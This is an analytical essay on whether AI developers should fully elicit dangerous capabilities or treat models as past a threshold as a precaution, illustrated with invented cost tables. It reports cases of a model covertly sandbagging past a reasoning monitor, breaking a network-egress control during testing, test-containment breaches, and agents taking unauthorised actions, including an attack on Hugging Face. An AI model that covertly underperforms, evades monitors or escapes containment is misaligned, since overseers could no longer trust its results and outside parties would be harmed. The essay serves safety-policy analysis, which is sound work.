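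Sandbagging could make those tests less reliable. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on WMDP questions and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning flagged fewer than 11 per cent of the questions on which Astra had held back, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly. The experiment shows that Astra can sandbag when told to, but it isn't evidence that Astra did so on the real tests. A developer that treats a model as past a threshold doesn't have to trust a low score for that threshold, but it still has to trust one to rule out the next.

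#### Safeguards that depend on the capability

Some safeguards depend on how well the developer knows what the model can do. Anthropic built its ASL-3 classifiers to stop people with basic scientific training from getting extended help over many steps. It did not design them to block single, commonly available facts or to stop every jailbreak. These protections might be the wrong ones if a model could also help an expert who needed only one difficult answer, and Anthropic would have to test for that ability to know whether the model had it.

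The problem is clearer when the safeguard has to contain the model itself. OpenAI gave Astra 22 challenges that involved breaking through software like the kind it uses in its own systems. Astra succeeded on 10, including breaking through one of three programs that control outgoing network traffic. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on one challenge. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on these programs because other layers surround them. But the results indicate which layers to strengthen, which OpenAI could not have learned from a Critical label alone.

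### Objections and replies

#### A designation hides how far past the line a model is

ChatGPT agent and Astra have the same High rating in biology, although OpenAI released them more than a year apart. The rating alone doesn't show that Astra scored 56 per cent on a set of virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, far above the 31 per cent threshold that OpenAI had set from experts' scores, but remained below the expert threshold on ProtocolQA.

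The rating can also lead readers to mistake a suspicion for a finding. Fortune (2025) reported that the High classification meant ChatGPT agent could give novices meaningful assistance, which OpenAI had said it could not confirm. When GPT-5.3-Codex came out, Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, and quoted its chief executive as calling it "our first model that hits 'high'".

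This confusion can make it unclear whether a company has kept its promises. In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. The reader wondered whether this difference meant that Anthropic had not technically broken an earlier commitment.

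Supporters can reply that the safeguards are the same either way. In *Claude 4 You*, the blogger thezvi defends Anthropic's decision, arguing that what a developer can rule out matters more than what it can prove. Developers can also publish the scores next to the rating, as OpenAI did for Astra. This answers much of the objection, but counting refusals as successes makes the scores harder to interpret. Astra scored 48 per cent on TroubleshootingBench without the adjustment and 63 per cent with it. OpenAI attributes some of the large jumps in its adjusted scores mostly to Astra refusing more often, so an increase may be weak evidence of what the model can do.

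#### Designations become routine

By February 2026, OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models". Anthropic's provisional step had also become normal practice. Anthropic's February risk report lists ASL-3 as the protection for Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, and names Sonnet 4 as the most capable model with only ASL-2. A developer that has already adopted the safeguards has less reason to pay for a laboratory trial to find out whether it needs them. Staff may also take a warning less seriously when it comes with every release.

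The designations have not been automatic, however. Anthropic left Sonnet 4 at the lower level, and OpenAI rated two coding models below High in cybersecurity before rating GPT-5.3-Codex High. Routine protection is also reasonable if most new models are close to the threshold or past it. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's 2026 policy puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a particular threshold and more on the overall risk.

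Developers could set a date by which they must confirm a precautionary designation, lift it or move the model up a level, so that the designation doesn't become permanent by default. The right date would depend on the subject. OpenAI settled the question about Astra's cyber capability in 25 days, partly because testers can quickly check whether an attack works. In biology, it still called the High rating precautionary in September 2026, 14 months after ChatGPT agent's release, and said further laboratory trials might change its conclusion.

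## Whether finding the ceiling is worth the risk

A precautionary designation lets a developer act without knowing a model's ceiling, but developers have usually gone on to make hazardous variants anyway. Whether they should do so depends on how valuable the extra knowledge is and how likely the variant is to cause harm.

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) recommended fine-tuning as a way to bring out abilities that a model doesn't normally show, but warned that the trained models, datasets and techniques could help other people do harm. If researchers had to invent a new way to make a model dangerous, they wrote, the work was arguably comparable to gain-of-function research, in which virologists give a virus new abilities to study it. They did not extend this comparison to standard fine-tuning methods.

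The comparison fits best when testers train a variant on scarce expert data. It is weaker for a copy that has only lost its refusals, because a thief with the original weights could make the same change. Stolen weights also do nothing until someone runs them, whereas an escaped virus can spread by itself. But a running model can do harm that nobody asked for, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

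### The case for full elicitation

Four premises support testing a model as thoroughly as a capable attacker would.

1. Attackers will elicit. Wallace and colleagues warn that "determined attackers may take open-weight models and fine-tune them", and the thousands of public models without refusals show that many people already do this. But few of those people seem to go beyond removing refusals, and the attackers best able to do more may have little reason to. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* suggests that states might find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to invest heavily in elicitation, at least until AI significantly exceeds human abilities.

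2. Weaker tests miss dangerous capabilities. The shipped version of gpt-oss scored 0 on OpenAI's questions about creating a biological threat, while a fine-tuned version beat the experts. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise says that testers have to elicit dangerous capabilities in order to assess some hazards. But most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser. This is good evidence for moderate elicitation and weaker evidence for trying to find the maximum.

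3. The result changes a decision. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its findings had contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. However, a good result that lets a planned release go ahead doesn't show that a bad result would have stopped it. The blogger thezvi doubts that companies can be relied on to agree in advance what they will do if a model crosses a threshold and then do it. He writes that "our civilization seems to lack this technology".

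4. Testers can contain the variant. There appears to be no public case of anyone stealing a helpful-only variant, and a test exposes a model to far fewer people than a release does. Stella Biderman, who runs the research non-profit EleutherAI, recommends testing on an "air-gapped network", one with no outside connection, in Red Sky Alliance's *Are AI Tests, Safety Risks?* But knowing how to contain a model doesn't mean that a company will do it. The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* reports that the methods are largely understood, but that cost and competition can discourage companies from using stronger ones.

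A result can also affect decisions outside the company. Shevlane and colleagues suggest using demonstrations to inform policymakers and the public about dangerous capabilities. A demonstration might persuade a legislator who would ignore a forecast, though it rarely needs to show the most a model can do.

### The case against full elicitation

The opposing argument has three premises.

1. The variant adds marginal hazard. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* uses helpful-only models to illustrate what a malicious employee might get access to, and warns that weak security could let outsiders in too. The concern is much weaker for a stripped copy of a public model.

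2. Containment fails at a real rate. Anthropic found three breaches in more than 141,000 cyber test runs, and SC Media reports that two of the affected organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them. In AISI's tests, agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 per cent. These figures count breaches and other unauthorised actions by agents during tests, however, not thefts of variants. Some of the breaches also came from one faulty test scenario, which the evaluator has since fixed.

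3. A cheaper method would support the same decision. OpenAI could treat Astra as High in biology by counting its refusals as correct answers, without asking a helpful-only version the same questions. But cheaper methods often can't show that a model is below the next threshold. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists cheap ways to infer rare or suppressed capabilities as a subject for further research, so testers can't yet count on having them.

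Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objects that the people harmed by a failed test may have had nothing to do with it. He told Transformer that the attack on Hugging Face was like a new plane crashing on a test flight and hitting "people who weren't even passengers". Blanchette, in *Accidental breach*, agrees that developers need to push their systems to the limit, but points out that they design their tests assuming that "the test stays inside its designated environment".

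According to the Polish news site XYZ's *Fałszywe tożsamości, psychologiczne ataki*, OpenAI and Anthropic responded to AISI's results by saying that the models behaved as they did because the testers had removed all the safeguards, and that the test conditions did not match everyday use. This may reassure their customers, but it doesn't answer the objection to full elicitation, which usually involves removing safeguards.

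Tests can do harm even when containment works. Shevlane and colleagues worry that if a developer learns from a rival's results that it is falling behind, it might spend less on safety to catch up. Results can also show hostile states or groups that a new kind of weapon is possible. Testers can limit these risks by restricting who sees the results, but then fewer outsiders can check them.

The two arguments are mostly compatible. Attackers elicit dangerous capabilities, ordinary tests miss some of them, and some variants add hazard. The remaining disagreement is mainly about amounts, including how often containment fails and how much a more accurate answer is worth.

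### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has tested a model only lightly, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the model has crossed a dangerous threshold unnoticed. Releasing it in that case would cause a loss of 100, in arbitrary units. Safeguards would cost 4 and prevent the whole loss. The developer could also make an elicited variant, which would show for certain whether the model had crossed the threshold. If the variant leaked, the loss would be 200, because it would not refuse requests and nobody could recall it. The comparison leaves out the cost of running the test.

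Let *p* be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, *L* the loss if it has and the developer does nothing, *c* the cost of safeguards, *V* the loss from a leaked variant, and *q* the chance of a leak.

| Policy | Expected cost | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | *pL* | 5 |
| Assume the threshold is crossed | *c* | 4 |
| Elicit fully, then add safeguards if needed | *pc* + *qV* | 0.2 + 200*q* |

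Eliciting costs 0.2 before any leak, because the developer pays for safeguards only in the 5 per cent of cases that need them. It is the cheapest of the three policies if the chance of a leak is below 1.9 per cent. Between 1.9 and 2.4 per cent, it costs more than assuming the threshold is crossed but less than doing nothing. Above 2.4 per cent, it costs the most.

In this example, the only benefit of eliciting a model's capabilities, rather than assuming it has crossed the threshold, is avoiding unnecessary safeguards. That benefit shrinks as the model becomes more likely to be past the threshold. The two policies have the same expected loss when *q* = *c*(1 − *p*)/*V*. If *p* were 50 per cent, eliciting would have the lower expected loss only if the chance of a leak were below 1 per cent.

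#### How likely a leak is

Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of *q*. Anthropic's three breaches occurred at a rate of about one in 47,000 runs. If each run independently had that chance of a breach, a programme of 1,000 runs would have about a 2.1 per cent chance of at least one, slightly above the first break-even point. But a breach by an agent isn't the same as a leaked variant, and none of these breaches is known to have caused anything like the loss of 200 in the example.

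The lack of reported thefts is not very reassuring either, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the theft may go unnoticed. Developers also differ in how well they protect their models. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

Developers can lower the chance of harm without giving up elicitation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has asked every organisation testing its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. Anthropic is also building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, by November 2026, the company had temporarily stopped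 many tests that give models internet access.

Such precautions can make a test less realistic. For example, a test without internet access can't measure how well an agent would use the internet. CSIS accepts this loss and argues that, after the recent containment failures, safe tests should not perfectly reproduce real conditions.

#### How the answer changes

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last two columns show how low the chance of a leak must be for eliciting to have a lower expected loss than each alternative.

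| Assumption changed | Cost of eliciting | Cheaper than assuming | Cheaper than doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 + 200*q* | Below 1.9% | Below 2.4% |
| Variant adds little marginal hazard, so a leak costs 20 | 0.2 + 20*q* | Below 19% | Below 24% |
| A leak does harm only if the model is past the threshold | 0.2 + 10*q* | Below 38% | Below 48% |
| Elicitation finds only 60% of crossings | 2.12 + 200*q* | Below 0.9% | Below 1.4% |
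| Elicitation wrongly flags 20% of safe models | 0.96 + 200*q* | Below 1.5% | Below 2.0% |
| Safeguards cost 1 | 0.05 + 200*q* | Below 0.5% | Below 2.5% |

Eliciting is worthwhile even with mediocre security if the variant adds little hazard, or if a leak does harm only when the model is past the threshold. The original example puts the harm from any leak at 200, but 95 per cent of the time the test would show that the model was below the threshold, and its variant would probably be much less dangerous. A developer could therefore run the test on a secure system and then relax the controls if the result was reassuring.

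Incomplete elicitation weakens the case for eliciting. If testers miss two in every five models that cross the threshold, the developer releases those models without the extra safeguards. The average loss from this is 2, which is most of the average loss from eliciting. If testers found fewer than about 21 per cent of crossings, assuming the threshold was crossed would lead to a smaller average loss than eliciting, even if no variant leaked.

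Testers will probably miss some dangerous capabilities. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) warns that fine-tuning doesn't help testers estimate what a model would gain from tools, scaffolds or a very large training run that taught it new skills. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* expects evaluators to outperform amateurs but perhaps not hostile states. Some testers also now get days with a model before release instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

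A developer can allow for missed capabilities by adding safeguards whenever a score comes close to the threshold. This would lead to more unnecessary safeguards, which would reduce the advantage of eliciting capabilities.

False alarms matter less in the example because the loss from each is only 4, but they may be common. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites an argument by Righetti that a model that passes a test of a dangerous capability isn't necessarily dangerous, though one that fails is probably safe in that respect.

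The row with cheaper safeguards helps explain why a precautionary designation suited Claude Opus 4. When safeguards cost little, there is little to gain from finding out whether a model needs them. For an open-weight model, however, the main safeguard is to keep the weights private. If that cost 30 instead of 4, doing nothing would look much cheaper than assuming the threshold was crossed, and a developer without better evidence would be tempted to publish the weights and hope the model was below the threshold. Eliciting would then cost 1.5 + 200*q*, which is cheaper than doing nothing if *q*, the chance of a leak, is below about 1.8 per cent.

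#### Who bears the cost

The example counts everyone's losses, but a developer may not. The developer pays for the safeguards, while a leaked variant would mostly harm other people. A developer that ignored harm to others would underestimate the losses from both eliciting and doing nothing.

This is a reason for outsiders to check the developer's estimate of the leak risk. According to Transformer, California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but sets no minimum standard for those practices. The largest developers must also send reports on these risks to the state, but the reports can stay private.

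### Less hazardous ways to test

Developers have options between full elicitation and none. They can make a weaker variant, make one from a weaker model, stop sooner or make fewer variants.

#### Removing refusals without further training

Testers can remove a model's refusals and give it tools without training it in biology or cyberattack. On gpt-oss, this would have captured most of the gain in biology, and the cyber training added little. This approach also comes close to what an ordinary attacker could do with a closed-weight model. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 to estimate the most that someone could get from the ordinary model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts.

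Suppose, again with invented numbers, that removing refusals alone finds 80 per cent of crossings and that a leak of the resulting variant causes a loss of 50 instead of 200. The expected loss is then 1.16 + 50*q*, where *q* is the chance of a leak. Full elicitation has the lowest expected loss if *q* is below about 0.6 per cent, removing refusals alone if it is between about 0.6 and 5.7 per cent, and assuming the threshold is crossed if it is higher.

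The method works less well when a developer has filtered dangerous subjects out of the training data, because an attacker might restore some of the missing ability with further training. Testers would need to train such a model at least somewhat in the subject, or allow a wide margin for the ability an attacker might restore.

#### Testing a smaller or earlier model

Testers can elicit a weaker model's dangerous capabilities and use the results to predict what a stronger model could do. Shevlane and colleagues recommend studying earlier models and small experimental ones before a large training run, because this may give early warning of a dangerous capability. If the forecast is worrying, the developer can change the training or build a smaller model. A leaked variant of a weak model would also do less harm than one of a strong model.

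The difficulty is making the prediction. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested that researchers might discover scaling laws that predict dangerous capabilities from a model's training data, algorithm and computing power. Shevlane and colleagues point out that some capabilities appear only in larger models, and others get worse as models grow before they improve.

In an invented example, three models of increasing size score 10, 20 and 30 after the same elicitation, and the threshold is 50. A straight line through these scores predicts 40 for the next model. If past predictions have been wrong by up to 5 points, the developer has some evidence that the model will score below the threshold. If they have been wrong by up to 15, the model could score as high as 55, so the developer can't rely on the prediction. Large jumps happen. For example, Astra solved about two and a half times as many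 of Irregular's challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Extrapolation is therefore more useful for deciding when to test the large model than for clearing it. It also requires testers to elicit every model in the series equally well. If they put less effort into the early models, the trend will partly reflect the extra effort they put into the later ones.

#### Stopping at the threshold

If a developer only needs to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, testers can stop once it has, without finding the best score the model could achieve. In Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Beth Barnes, whose team later became METR, described checking whether a powerful model met "some minimum capability threshold". At the time, the test was whether the model could plausibly copy itself and keep running without human help.

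Testers can start with the least hazardous methods and stop once the model is clearly above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50, and the model scores 40 with good prompts, 47 with its refusals removed and 58 with a browser. If the margin of error is 4 points, the testers can stop at 58 without training the model in the subject. If the last score had been 51, they would need to repeat the test, because the result could be due to chance.

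This rule prevents testers from making a dangerous model more dangerous. It doesn't help when a model stays below the threshold, because testers have to keep trying to elicit the capability before they can rule it out. But the variants this produces are usually less hazardous.

The main disadvantage of stopping at the threshold, as with a precautionary designation, is that the developer doesn't learn how far past it the model is. The testers would also be under pressure to continue, because a higher score is more striking. A developer could write the stopping rule before the test and have someone outside the testing team enforce it.

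#### Testing only when a decision depends on it

Before making a variant, a developer could write down which decision the test will inform, what score would change that decision and who will act on the result. If no plausible score would change the decision, the developer doesn't need the variant. This would rule out full elicitation when, for example, a developer has already adopted the safeguards for one threshold and the model is clearly far below the next.

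A written rule also makes it easier for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its word, though it wouldn't force the company to act, which is thezvi's concern. Outsiders couldn't check this for gpt-oss because OpenAI refused to disclose its biology thresholds.

The rule could cause testers to miss dangers nobody had thought of. Shevlane and colleagues say it is hard to anticipate every way a highly capable model could cause extreme harm, and a test designed around one decision may not reveal other dangers. Developers could also do open-ended testing with prompts and tools before deciding whether to change the weights.

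These rules would still have allowed OpenAI to train gpt-oss in biology and cyberattack, because it had to decide whether to publish weights that it could never recall and that attackers could train. The case for making Astra's helpful-only version in biology is less clear. OpenAI needed to know whether the model was below Critical, and on one test the ordinary version scored 0.42 against a provisional threshold of 0.75. A developer that required a margin of 0.30 could have stopped there, but one that required a wider margin would have needed the helpful-only version. Removing the refusals added only 0.03 to the score, but OpenAI could not have known this without making that version.
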